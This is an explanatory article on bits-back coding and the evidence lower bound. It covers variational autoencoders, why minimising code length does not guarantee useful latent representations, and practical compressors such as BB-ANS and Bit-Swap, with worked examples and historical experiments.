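# Bits-back coding and why variational inference does not by itself guarantee good representations

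## What do code lengths have to do with latent variables?

Bits-back coding is a method of lossless data compression, which lets a receiver rebuild the original data exactly. It uses a latent-variable model, a probability model that explains each item of data, x, through an unobserved quantity, z, called the latent. The sender transmits a value of z along with x, and the receiver then recovers bits that offset part of the length added by z. In theory, the average net length of the message equals the quantity that variational inference minimises. Variational inference is a standard way of fitting latent-variable models that are too complicated for exact calculation, so training a model with it is in effect a search for a short code.

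Many people who train such models are not interested in compression. They want z as a summary of x for other tasks, such as classifying images from only a few labelled examples. Searching for short codes does not by itself guarantee such a summary.

### Code length, entropy and the cost of a wrong model

A code assigns each possible item its own string of bits, and a good code assigns shorter strings to more common items. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) uses the example of Morse code, in which "e" is one dot and the rarer "s" is three. Morse code also needs pauses between letters, because otherwise "eee" and "s" would be identical. A prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, doesn't need pauses.

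Short codewords are scarce. In a prefix-free code, the codeword 0 rules out every other codeword that starts with 0, which is half of all possible strings, and the codeword 10 rules out a quarter. A codeword of length L always uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of the strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. Choosing the lengths is therefore like dividing a total probability of 1 among the items. The division with the shortest average message gives each item a share equal to its actual probability p(x), and setting 2^(−L) = p(x) gives

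L = −log₂ p(x).

The code length of x is −log₂ p(x) bits. If a source emits the letter a with probability 1/4, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/4, the formula gives lengths of 2, 1 and 2 bits, which are exactly the lengths of the codewords 10, 0 and 11. The average is 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits per letter. This average, the expected value of −log₂ p(x), is the entropy of the source, written H.

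Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can do better. *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (Townsend, 2021) gives an informal version of the theorem, in which a long run of N independent draws can be compressed into slightly more than N × H bits with negligible risk of losing information, but compressing it into fewer than N × H bits almost certainly loses some.

A letter with probability 1/3 should ideally take about 1.58 bits, but a codeword must be a whole number of bits long, so a code that treats letters one at a time can waste up to a bit on each. Arithmetic coding and the newer asymmetric numeral systems encode a whole sequence together and, as Yang and colleagues report, waste at most about two bits on the entire message. Theorists therefore treat −log p(x) as the length of x, even when it is not a whole number. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the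 nat, about 1.44 bits.

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs or of English sentences, so in practice a code rests on a model, and the model is wrong to some degree. Suppose someone designs a code for the three letters in the mistaken belief that a has probability 1/2 and b and c have 1/4 each. The lengths become 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the average over the real source rises to 1.75. The extra quarter of a bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the true distribution p to the wrong one w:

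KL(p‖w) = the average, over x drawn from p, of log₂ [p(x) / w(x)].

The KL divergence between p and w is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, since swapping p and w usually changes its value.

The average code length is thus the entropy of the data plus the divergence from the data to the model. The entropy is fixed, so shortening the average code means improving the model's fit. Maximum likelihood, the usual method of training probability models, raises the average of log p(x) over the training examples, and Townsend therefore considers it the right objective for lossless compression. Yu (2020), in *A Tutorial on VAEs*, notes that a raw colour value in an image takes 8 bits and that the best models of the time needed a little less than 3.

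### Models with a latent

Bamler (2022), in lecture notes on compression, introduces latent variables with newspaper headlines. "Labor" and "votes" often appear in the same headline, as do "goal" and "team". A natural explanation is that each headline has a topic, which makes some words more likely than others. The topic is a latent variable because we observe only the words. A model that first draws a topic, then draws each word independently given that topic, can reproduce these correlations.

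A latent-variable model has two parts. The prior, p(z), is the distribution it assigns to latents before anyone has seen any data. The decoder, p(x|z), is its distribution over data given a latent. Together they determine the probability of the data,

p(x) = the sum over all z of p(z) p(x|z),

with an integral in place of the sum when z is continuous. They also determine the true posterior, the distribution of latents given a data point, by Bayes' rule: p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x).

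The three-letter source can be described this way. A fair coin toss sets z to 0 or 1. If z = 0, the source emits a or b with equal probability; if z = 1, it emits b or c with equal probability. The letter a then has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and so does c, while b can arise in both ways and has probability 1/2. The entropy is 1.5 bits, as before. The posterior over z is certain for a, which can only come from z = 0, and for c, which can only come from z = 1. Given b, z is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

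The sum for p(x) has two terms when the latent is one coin, but 2^64 terms when it is 64 coins. *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding* (2019) describes bits-back coding as relevant in this situation, where coding directly with p(x) is infeasible but coding with p(z) and with p(x|z) may each be easy. The same intractable sum is the denominator of the posterior. Variational inference avoids both problems by replacing the posterior with a substitute q(z|x), the encoder, from a family that is easy to compute with.

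### The evidence lower bound

The inequality that makes the substitute useful takes a few lines, which Yu also sets out. Bayes' rule, rearranged, holds for every z:

−log p(x) = −log p(x|z) − log p(z) + log p(z|x).

Add log q(z|x) and subtract it again, then group the terms:

−log p(x) = −log p(x|z) + log [q(z|x) / p(z)] − log [q(z|x) / p(z|x)].

The left side does not depend on z, so averaging both sides over latents drawn from the encoder leaves it unchanged. On the right, the last two terms turn into KL divergences:

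−log p(x) = average of −log p(x|z) + KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x)).

Nobody can compute the final term, because it contains the true posterior. But the quantity it subtracts is never negative, so dropping the term leaves an upper bound on the code length of x. Reversing the sign gives a lower bound on log p(x). Statisticians call p(x) the evidence, so this bound is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

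The negative ELBO has two parts, and Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, name them in the vocabulary of compression. The distortion, D, is the average of −log p(x|z) over the data and the encoder's latents: the cost of sending the data once the latent is known. The rate, R, is the average of KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)), the net cost of sending the latent. It is a net cost because sending z outright takes −log p(z) bits, of which bits-back coding refunds −log q(z|x). So

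negative ELBO = R + D.

In the three-letter model all of this is easy to check by hand. Let the encoder be the true posterior.

| Letter | Probability | −log₂ p(x) | Encoder's probability of z = 0 | Cost of latent (KL) | Cost of letter given latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| b | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| c | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
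| Average | | 1.5 bits | | R = 0.5 bits | D = 1 bit |

For every letter, the last two columns add up to the ideal code length, because the encoder is exact and the dropped term is zero. If a cruder encoder always chooses z = 0 for b, the latent for b takes 1 bit instead of 0, and the total for b rises from 1 bit to 2. This extra bit is the divergence of the encoder's distribution, which puts all its probability on z = 0, from the true posterior, which gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Averaged over all three letters, R is now 1, D is still 1, and the code is half a bit longer than necessary.

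### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013) turned this bound into a practical training method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Their variational autoencoder (VAE) is a latent-variable model whose encoder and decoder are neural networks trained together on the ELBO. Rezende and colleagues published the same kind of model at about the same time.

In a typical VAE, the encoder network takes a data point and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of z. These define a normal distribution, from which the program draws a latent. The decoder network takes that latent and outputs the parameters of a distribution over x, such as a normal distribution for real-valued data or a Bernoulli distribution for each pixel of a black-and-white image. The prior is usually a standard normal distribution with independent coordinates (an isotropic Gaussian), which has no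 parameters to learn.

Training adjusts both networks by gradient steps, but drawing z at random between them leaves no direct way to differentiate the result with respect to μ and σ. Kingma and Welling rewrite the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise supplied as an extra input, so gradients can pass through μ and σ. In their experiments, one draw per data point was enough, provided that each gradient step averaged over about a hundred points.

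The rate needs no sampling over z at all. Each coordinate of the latent costs

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

A latent coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 matches the prior and adds nothing to the rate. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds about 0.82 nats, or 1.2 bits. The rate rises as the encoder's output moves away from the prior, whether its centre shifts or its spread narrows, and those same changes let the decoder tell data points apart. Lower distortion thus tends to come with a higher rate. Yu stresses that the two terms in a VAE have equal weight because both count the length of one message, so a bit used for the latent counts as much as a bit used for the data. In other autoencoders with a penalty on the latent, the designer tunes the penalty's weight by hand until the results look right.

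### What people want from the latent

The encoder's output for a data point is also a representation of it, and Kingma and Welling list representation among the uses of their method. In the review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) give the classic account of a good representation as one that captures the underlying factors that explain the data and is a useful input for a later predictor. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) addresses how well z picks out the information that later tasks need and how efficiently it holds that information.

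The emphasis on later tasks is fairly recent. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025), researchers traditionally learned from unlabelled data to compress or visualise it, and seldom for prediction. Now they learn representations from huge unlabelled collections largely so that a predictor will need fewer labels. They therefore usually test a representation by freezing it, training a small model called a probe on it for some task, and measuring the probe's score, as *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes. Researchers disagree about whether this test is enough, but nearly all want a latent that is informative about the data, compact and helpful for later tasks.

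Of these wishes, informativeness has the simplest exact measure. The mutual information I(x;z) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the latent that comes from seeing the data, and equally the other way round. In symbols it is the average of log [q(z|x) / q(z)], where q(z) is the aggregated posterior, the distribution of latents obtained by encoding the whole dataset. It is zero when z is independent of x. When z is a perfect copy of x it equals the entropy of the data, and Alemi and colleagues remark that in that case one has arguably done nothing meaningful with the data either. They also show that rate and distortion bracket it:

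H − D ≤ I(x;z) ≤ R.

In the three-letter model, the coin has 1 bit of uncertainty before the letter is seen. With the exact encoder, half a bit remains on average afterwards, because only a b leaves the coin undecided. The exact encoder's mutual information is therefore 0.5 bits, and both bounds are tight. With the cruder encoder, the letter fully determines z, which is 0 with probability 3/4, so the mutual information is the entropy of a 3/4–1/4 split, about 0.81 bits. The exact encoder gives the shortest code, half a bit shorter than the cruder encoder's, but its latent reveals less about the letter.

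The ELBO has no term for any of the three desired properties. Mutual information enters only indirectly, through the rate, which the ELBO penalizes. This penalty encourages compactness somewhat, but a latent can have a low rate because it is concise or because it carries little information, and the formula does not separate the two cases. R + D also contains no labels or downstream predictions, so it does not measure how useful the latent is for later tasks.

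Averaging the earlier identity over the data gives the same conclusion in a sharper form:

R + D = H + KL(data‖model) + average KL(encoder‖true posterior).

The entropy H is fixed. The second term compares the model's p(x) with the real distribution of the data, and z appears in it only as a variable that is summed out. Alemi and colleagues' central complaint about maximum likelihood is that the loss depends only on p(x), so it does not measure the quality of the representation. In the lecture slides *Probabilistic Representation Learning*, Huszár calls this a mismatch, since people train these models to make p(x) fit the data and then judge them by how useful p(z|x) is. The last term does involve z, but it measures only how closely the encoder matches the posterior of whatever model training has produced. If that posterior is the same for every x, an encoder that ignores the data can match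 it perfectly.

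## How does bits-back coding refund the cost of sending a latent?

The simplest way to send data through a latent-variable model is a two-part code. The sender picks a latent z, sends it with a code based on the prior p(z), and then sends x with a code based on the decoder p(x|z). In the three-letter model the coin is fair, so sending its side takes 1 bit. Each side leaves two equally likely letters, so sending the letter takes 1 more bit. Every letter therefore takes 2 bits, although the entropy of the source is only 1.5 bits.

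Suppose 0 stands for a and 1 for b when z = 0, and 0 stands for b and 1 for c when z = 1. With the bit for z in front, a becomes 00 and c becomes 11, but b has two codewords, 01 and 10. A sender who always uses 01 for b wastes 10, which is a quarter of the code space.

Bits-back coding uses the choice between the two codewords to send extra data. Suppose the sender also has to deliver another file, already compressed, so that its bits look like coin tosses. Whenever the sender encodes a b, the next bit of that file decides between 01 and 10. The receiver decodes a b either way and learns the file's bit from the codeword.

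### The protocol from both sides

The sender and the receiver both have the prior, the decoder and the encoder q(z|x), and the sender also has a supply of spare bits to deliver. To send one item x, the sender

1. runs the encoder on x and uses spare bits to choose a z from q(z|x);
2. transmits z with the code for p(z);
3. transmits x with the code for p(x|z).

The receiver, in the order that Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, set out,

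1. decodes z with the code for p(z);
2. decodes x with the code for p(x|z);
3. runs the same encoder on x and so obtains the same q(z|x);
4. works out which spare bits lead to this z, and keeps them.

The receiver can compute q(z|x) only after recovering x exactly. A small error in x would change the encoder's output, and the receiver would then read the wrong spare bits out of z.

Here is the protocol for the message b, a, c, b, with spare bits 1 and 0 and the true posterior as the encoder.

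| Letter | Encoder's distribution over z | Spare bit used | Transmitted | Spare bit recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| a | always 0 | none | 00 | none |
| c | always 1 | none | 11 | none |
| b | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 01 | 0 |

The sender transmits eight bits for the four letters, but two of those bits belong to the other file, so the letters take a net six bits, or 1.5 each. Every b carries one bit of the other file, while a and c carry none. Since half of all letters are b, the average net length falls from 2 bits per letter to 1.5, which is the entropy.

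Bits-back coding saves space only if the spare bits carry data the receiver needs. If the sender has no second file to deliver, each letter still takes 2 bits. Practical compressors avoid this problem by taking the spare bits from the compressed form of earlier items.

An even choice between two latents uses exactly one spare bit. For an uneven choice, the sender treats the spare bits as a compressed message and decompresses them with a code for q(z|x). Suppose the encoder gives four latents the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, with codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The sender reads spare bits until they complete a codeword. Random bits begin with 0 half of the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and so on, so each latent is chosen with the probability the encoder gives it. Choosing a latent this way uses −log₂ q(z|x) spare bits. The receiver, who knows z, recovers them by writing down the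 codeword for z. Arithmetic coding and asymmetric numeral systems extend this to probabilities such as 0.9, where choosing the latent uses a fraction of a bit.

### The net length

For a given x and z, the sender transmits −log p(z) − log p(x|z) and the receiver recovers −log q(z|x). The difference is

log q(z|x) − log p(z) − log p(x|z).

Averaging over the latents that the encoder produces, and grouping the first two terms, gives

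average of log [q(z|x) / p(z)] + average of −log p(x|z) = KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) + average of −log p(x|z).

When also averaged over the data, the first part is the rate R and the second is the distortion D, and their sum is the negative ELBO. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) give the same result for VAEs in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*. They explain that the plain two-part code is inefficient, since the encoder's choice of z can carry a second message whose length equals the entropy of q(z|x). After subtracting that entropy from the expected code length, minimising what remains is the same as maximising the ELBO.

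When the encoder is the true posterior, the net length does not depend on which z the spare bits picked. By Bayes' rule, p(z) p(x|z) = p(x) p(z|x), so the posterior cancels against the encoder and leaves −log p(x). With any other encoder, the net length varies with z. It can be above or below −log p(x) for a single draw, but its average is above.

### Why the latent costs less than its codeword

The sender really does transmit −log p(z) bits for the latent. The rate is smaller because it subtracts the encoder's entropy:

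KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) = average of −log p(z) − entropy of q(z|x).

The sender can use any uncertainty that the encoder leaves about z to transmit spare bits. For the letter b, the encoder leaves one bit of uncertainty, which is as many bits as it takes to send the coin, so the latent adds no net bits to the message.

The refund matters even more for continuous latents. A real number has infinitely many digits, so the sender has to round z to a grid of some width t. The prior gives a grid cell a probability of about t × p(z), where p(z) is a density, so the rounded value has a code length of about −log t − log p(z), which grows as the grid gets finer. But the encoder gives the same cell a probability of about t × q(z|x), so the refund is about −log t − log q(z|x), and the −log t terms cancel in the net code length.

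Take again the latent coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, whose rate is about 1.2 bits.

| Grid width t | Average bits to send z | Average bits refunded | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12.2 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.000001 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 1.2 |

A thousandfold finer grid adds ten bits to both columns. Hinton and van Camp, whose 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* gave the method its name, warn that the first figure looks alarming and promise "a big refund at the end". In a plain two-part code, by contrast, the designer has to choose a precision. Honkela and Valpola explain that if the grid is too fine, the parameters take many bits to send, and if it is too coarse, the parameters get poor values and the data take more bits.

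Now that the grid no longer affects the rate, the rate depends on how sharply the encoder pins z down relative to the prior. With μ = 1, narrowing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the rate from 1.2 bits to 3.3, and narrowing it to 0.01 raises the rate to 6.6. Widening σ to 1 lowers the rate to 0.7. A vague encoder has a low rate because most of what the sender transmits for z is spare bits. Distortion rises, however, because the decoder receives a noisier z and predicts x less well. Hinton and van Camp describe the same trade-off for noisy network weights, where high-variance weights take fewer bits to communicate but the errors take more.

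At μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the encoder matches the prior, the refund covers the whole cost of the latent.

### What an inexact encoder costs

The ELBO comes from dropping the term KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x)), the divergence of the encoder from the true posterior. In a bits-back code, the message is on average longer than the ideal −log p(x) by exactly this term.

Suppose the encoder for b gives z = 0 a probability of 0.9 and z = 1 a probability of 0.1, although the true posterior is even. The codewords 01 and 10 still take 2 bits each. Choosing z = 0 now uses up only 0.152 spare bits, because that choice was nearly certain, while choosing z = 1 uses up 3.32. The average refund is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits, so b takes a net 1.531 bits instead of 1. When z = 1 comes up, the receiver recovers more bits than the sender transmitted for that letter, but this happens too rarely to make up for the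 small refunds from z = 0.

| Encoder's probabilities for b (z = 0, z = 1) | Refund on b | Net cost of b | Average over all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.971 | 1.029 | 1.515 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.469 | 1.531 | 1.766 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Small errors in the encoder lengthen the message very little, but the excess grows quickly as the encoder becomes overconfident. The last row is the plain two-part code again, because a sender who never varies the latent cannot use the choice of latent to carry spare bits.

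The direction of the divergence matters. Leaving out a latent that is possible under the posterior adds a limited penalty, here at most one bit, but giving any probability to a latent that is impossible under the posterior makes the penalty infinite. If the encoder for the letter a sometimes chose z = 1, the sender would have to code a with a decoder that assigns it probability zero, so no codeword would exist. Training on code length therefore tends to make an encoder too narrow rather than too wide when its family is too simple to match the posterior. Honkela and Valpola point out that someone who only wanted the best approximation to the posterior, under the usual logarithmic score, would minimise the divergence in the opposite direction. The ELBO has the direction it does because it measures code length.

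The distribution over latents that gives the shortest code can also be worked out from the codeword lengths alone. Say an item has three codewords, of 2, 3 and 3 bits. Always using the shortest takes 2 bits. Suppose instead that each codeword is picked with probability proportional to 2^(−length), which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The average length rises to 2.5 bits because the longer codewords are used half the time, but the choice has an entropy of 1.5 bits, which bits-back coding recovers, so the net length is 1 bit.

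*Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* (Hinton and Zemel, 1994) defines the energy of a latent as the total number of bits needed to send the latent and then the data. The net code length is the expected energy minus the entropy of the distribution from which the latent is drawn. This has the same form as the Helmholtz free energy in physics. The distribution that minimises it is the Boltzmann distribution, in which a latent becomes exponentially less likely as its energy rises, and here that distribution is the true posterior.

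Computing that distribution means going through every possible latent, which is feasible only for small models. Frey and Hinton, in *Efficient stochastic source coding*, tested how many bits an approximation could recover. Their model, a network of binary variables, had 2^60 possible codewords for each item of real data, too many to enumerate, so they chose codewords from a tractable approximation to the Boltzmann distribution. The resulting rate was nearly half that of sending the shortest codeword for each item, which means that almost half of the shortest codeword's length had gone on specifying a choice the receiver did not need.

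Chen and colleagues doubt that the remaining gap between approximate and true posteriors will close in practice, and they use this gap to explain why trained models leave latents unused.

### From clustering to variational learning

Chris Wallace, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, arrived at the refund by fixing a fault in Snob, a clustering program from 1968. Snob sorts items into classes by searching for the classification that gives the shortest message. The message describes each class, names the class of every item, and then gives the item's measurements in terms of its class. An item's class is a latent, and the early program sent it outright, without a refund. Wallace (1991) reports in *Classification by minimum-message-length inference*, a paper for a 1990 conference, that this made the estimates inconsistent and that a "novel coding trick" corrected them. Lecture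 notes from Monash University (2005), which use the term "borrowed bits", date the trick to a 1986 paper by Wallace.

Suppose measurements come from two equally common classes, each normal with a standard deviation of 1, with centres 2 apart. Naming an item's class takes 1 bit. If the program assigns every item to the nearer centre, it cuts the data at the midpoint, and each half has a standard deviation of about 0.8, against 1.41 for the data as a whole. Knowing the class therefore saves log₂(1.41 / 0.8), or about 0.82 bits, on the measurement. This is less than the 1 bit needed to name the class, so the shortest message uses a single class even though there are two, and its advantage grows with more data. *Intrinsic classification by MML* (Wallace and Dowe, 1994) gives 2.5 standard deviations as the separation below which this happens, however large the sample.

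Forcing the program to keep two classes would not help much, because the centres of the two halves would be about 2.3 apart instead of 2, and their spread of 0.8 would be too small. Wallace and Dowe (2000), in *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions*, attribute both distortions to definite assignment.

Bits-back coding refunds the bits used to choose between classes. An item halfway between the centres could equally belong to either class, so the sender picks one at random and gets 1 bit back. An item far out on one side gets almost nothing back. After the refund, the net code length of each item is minus the log of its probability under the mixture of both classes. That mixture is the true distribution in this example, so any single class gives a longer code on average, and with enough data the saving exceeds the bits needed to describe the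 second class. The program then finds two classes if it counts the refund and one if it doesn't.

Wallace and Dowe's 1994 paper also says where the random choices could come from. A message in an optimal code looks like a string of random bits, so reading it backwards from the last item would supply them. The program doesn't have to do this, because it only needs to calculate the message's length, not write the message.

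Hinton and van Camp applied the argument to the weights of a neural network. The sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and the receiver knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its errors, which let the receiver reconstruct the correct outputs. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the shortest total message. If every weight has the same fine precision and a fixed Gaussian prior, the number of bits needed for the weights reduces to weight decay, a standard penalty on squared weights. Hinton and van Camp instead gave each weight a mean and a variance, so that a weight whose exact value hardly affects the predictions could have a high variance and need fewer net bits. After reconstructing the correct outputs, the receiver repeats the sender's whole learning algorithm, rather than running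 an encoder network, to get the same distributions over the weights. The receiver can then recover the random bits that picked the transmitted values.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a task with very little data: predicting how effective a peptide molecule is from 128 measurements, with 105 molecules for training and 420 for testing. The network had 521 adjustable weights, about five for each training example. Its squared error, relative to always guessing the mean, was 0.967 with no limit on the weights, 0.317 with well-tuned weight decay, and 0.286 with the new method. The gain over weight decay is modest and comes from one task, and Hinton and van Camp call the results preliminary.

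In the same experiment, which comes from the first neural network paper on bits-back coding, the network with the shortest description predicted the average for every molecule, with a relative error of about 1. All its weights were equal and negative except the output unit's bias. To get the useful network, Hinton and van Camp had to count only 5 per cent of the weights' description length at the start of training and raise that share to 100 per cent in steps. They call the short, useless solution "a serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their way of coding the weights. Their way of counting bits may be partly responsible, since their prior was adjustable and they did not include the bits needed to send it.

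A year later, Hinton and Zemel applied bits-back coding to the hidden representation instead of the weights, as a VAE does. Their autoencoder turns each input into a code with one set of weights, called recognition weights, and rebuilds the input from the code with another set. The sender transmits the second set, then the codes and the reconstruction errors. The sender does not transmit the recognition weights, because the receiver can relearn them from the data and so recover the bits that picked the codes. The second set is sent only once, so its contribution to the message length becomes negligible with a great deal of data, and Hinton and Zemel leave it out.

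The test data were 200 images of smooth curves, each 8 by 12 pixels and determined by the heights of five control points. The network encoded each image by choosing one hidden unit from each of four pools of six. After training, each pool represented the height of one segment of the curve. New images took about 18 bits for the reconstruction errors and 7 for the code, 25 in all. A network that chose one unit from a single pool of 24 needed only 4 bits for the code but 36 for the errors. Here the shorter total description came with a readable representation, helped by the curves' few degrees of freedom and by an architecture whose separate pools could divide them up.

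Hinton and Zemel's encoder chose from each pool independently, although the true posterior does not factor that way, and the mismatch adds bits to the message. They saw that training can reduce the extra bits by improving the encoder or by changing the decoder until its posterior is nearly independent, so the restriction on the encoder also shapes the model.

In 2004, Honkela and Valpola used the code-length interpretation of variational methods to diagnose a model that was performing unexpectedly badly. The model explained data through a few underlying sources, with a layer of hidden variables in between that was meant only to help compute a nonlinear mapping. When they examined each term of the objective, they found that several hidden variables had code lengths comparable to those of the sources. These variables were carrying information that the sources were supposed to carry, and the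 model had become almost linear. Holding the hidden variables back early in training improved both the recovered sources and the total code length.

Their other experiments concern independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate sources from recordings of their mixtures. In an artificial problem with 300 dimensions and only 400 samples, the standard algorithm FastICA drifted towards sources concentrated in isolated spikes, even when it started at the correct answer. The recovered sources had absolute correlations of at most 0.27 with the true ones. The bits-back method kept correlations between 0.66 and 0.94, because describing a source that explains a single sample takes as many bits as it saves.

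The code length gave no such protection on magnetic recordings of brain activity from 122 channels. Many of the recovered sources were bumps, active for one short stretch of the recording and near zero elsewhere. Honkela and Valpola report that bumps persist even with large amounts of data. The recordings varied smoothly over time, which the model could not represent, so it could save bits by dividing the recording into stretches and giving a source to each. The resulting bumps do not correspond to anything in the brain. Honkela and Valpola recommend a model whose sources have their own dynamics. Filtering out the slow changes beforehand also suppresses the bumps, but may remove part of the signal.

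## Do working compressors reach the bits-back length?

If someone compresses a dataset using a trained model and bits-back coding, the average number of bits per item in the file should equal the bits-back length, which is the negative ELBO. For more than twenty years almost nobody could check this on a realistic model. Wallace's clustering program calculated message lengths without writing the messages, and Townsend notes that the coder Frey and Hinton built in the 1990s was demonstrated only on binary images of 8 by 8 pixels.

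Two practical problems made the bits-back length hard to reach. The sender needs spare bits before encoding anything, and often has no second file to supply them. The entropy coder, which turns probabilities into bits, also has to return bits in the reverse of the order in which it stored them.

### Storing the message as a stack

In chaining, the spare bits come from the dataset itself. The sender encodes the first item, uses some of the resulting bits to choose the latent for the next item, and continues this way through the data. The receiver recovers those bits only after decoding the later item and needs them to decode the earlier one, so it has to decode the items in reverse order.

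Arithmetic coding decodes symbols in the order they were encoded. Frey worked around this by ending the arithmetic code after each item, which typically wasted 2 to 32 bits each time.

Asymmetric numeral systems (ANS), which Jarek Duda introduced in 2009, work like a stack, so the last symbol in is the first out. ANS stores the message as one large whole number. For two equally likely symbols, 0 and 1, the sender adds a symbol to the message by doubling the number and adding the symbol's value. The receiver recovers the symbol by checking whether the number is odd or even, then halves the number, rounding down. Each symbol lengthens the number by one binary digit.

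When the probabilities are unequal, ANS assigns each symbol a share of the whole numbers proportional to its probability. For the letters a, b and c with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, every run of four numbers contains one for a, two for b and one for c. Storing a letter replaces the current number n with the n-th number assigned to that letter, counting from zero. This roughly quadruples n for a, adding 2 bits, and roughly doubles it for b, adding 1 bit.

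The sender can also take a symbol out using a different distribution from the one used to put the bits in. A bits-back coder draws a latent from the encoder this way. Storing the latent again with the encoder's distribution restores the number exactly.

In the three-letter model from the earlier sections, the latent z is a fair coin flip, z = 0 allows a or b, and z = 1 allows b or c. The sender starts with the number 13 as a supply of spare bits and encodes b, a, b.

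| Letter | Take out z using the encoder | Store the letter given z | Store z using the prior | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 13 | 4 |
| b | z = 1, leaving 6 | 12 | 25 | 5 |
| a | z = 0 for certain, leaving 25 | 50 | 100 | 7 |
| b | z = 0, leaving 50 | 101 | 202 | 8 |

Each b adds one digit and the a adds two, which are their ideal code lengths. The bit used to choose the last latent came from the code for a. The receiver starts from 202, reverses every step, reads b, a, b and ends with 13. The only overhead is the four digits at the start, known as the initial bits, and the overhead per letter would shrink with more letters.

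### BB-ANS on handwritten digits

*Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables Using Bits Back Coding* (Townsend, Bird and Barber, 2019) introduced BB-ANS, which combines bits-back coding with ANS and was the first bits-back coder for continuous latents. It divides each latent coordinate into buckets that are equally probable under the prior. Townsend, Bird and Barber found that using more than 16 bits of precision per coordinate brought negligible gains.

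They tested on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained one small VAE with 40 latent coordinates on a black-and-white version and another with 50 on the original 256 grey levels, then compressed images not used in training.

| Bits per pixel | Black-and-white MNIST | Greyscale MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 8 |
| Negative ELBO on the test set | 0.19 | 1.39 |
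| BB-ANS | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| bz2 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| gzip | 0.33 | 1.64 |
| WebP | 0.44 | 2.10 |
| PNG | 0.78 | 2.79 |

The compressed files were within about 1 per cent of the size given by the negative ELBO. Starting the chain took around 400 bits, more than two compressed black-and-white images take up, but this is 0.04 bits per image over a test set of 10,000 images.

Some of the remaining gap may come from spare bits that are not quite random. After each image, the top of the stack holds the latent coded with the prior, and those bits are uniformly random only if the aggregated posterior q(z) equals the prior. The two usually differ in a trained VAE, but the effect on file size here was small.

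The comparison with other compressors is weaker evidence. On greyscale images, BB-ANS beat bz2, a general-purpose program, by less than 1 per cent. PNG and WebP files carry metadata that is large relative to such tiny images, so Townsend calls the comparison with them "not particularly fair". The sizes in the table also exclude the networks, which the receiver needs. Judging by its layer sizes, the VAE for black-and-white images has about 170,000 weights, which at 32 bits each would take up more than three times as much space as the compressed test set. Sending the weights would save space overall only for a much larger collection of images.

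Reaching the ELBO also doesn't make the model a good one. Townsend lists a PixelCNN, a model with no latent that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. It assigns the greyscale test set a code length of 0.65 bits per pixel, less than half the VAE's.

### Deeper latents and larger images

Better latent-variable models often have several layers of latents, where each layer generates the one below it and the lowest generates the data. In *Bit-Swap*, Kingma, Abbeel and Ho (2019) trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. (This is Friso Kingma, not the Kingma of the VAE paper.) The negative ELBO fell from 4.57 bits per dimension with one layer to 3.78 with eight. A dimension is one colour value of one pixel, which takes 8 bits uncompressed.

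BB-ANS must take all the latents out of the message before storing the image, so it needs more initial bits with every layer. Bit-Swap interleaves the steps. It takes out only the lowest latent, stores the image, uses the bits the image just added to take out the next latent, stores the lowest latent, and continues upwards.

| Layers | Negative ELBO | BB-ANS, 1 image | Bit-Swap, 1 image | BB-ANS, average over 100 | Bit-Swap, average over 100 |
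|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.83 | 12.66 | 6.76 | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 3.81 | 22.30 | 6.72 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| 8 | 3.78 | 44.24 | 6.53 | 4.19 | 3.82 |

With eight layers, BB-ANS turns a single image into a file more than five times its uncompressed size. Even after 100 images, BB-ANS produces a longer file with the deeper, better model than with the shallow one. With Bit-Swap, depth shortens the files from the start, though the code length of the first image is still well above the ELBO. But Bit-Swap requires each layer to depend only on the layer next to it, which rules out the skip connections that help very deep models.

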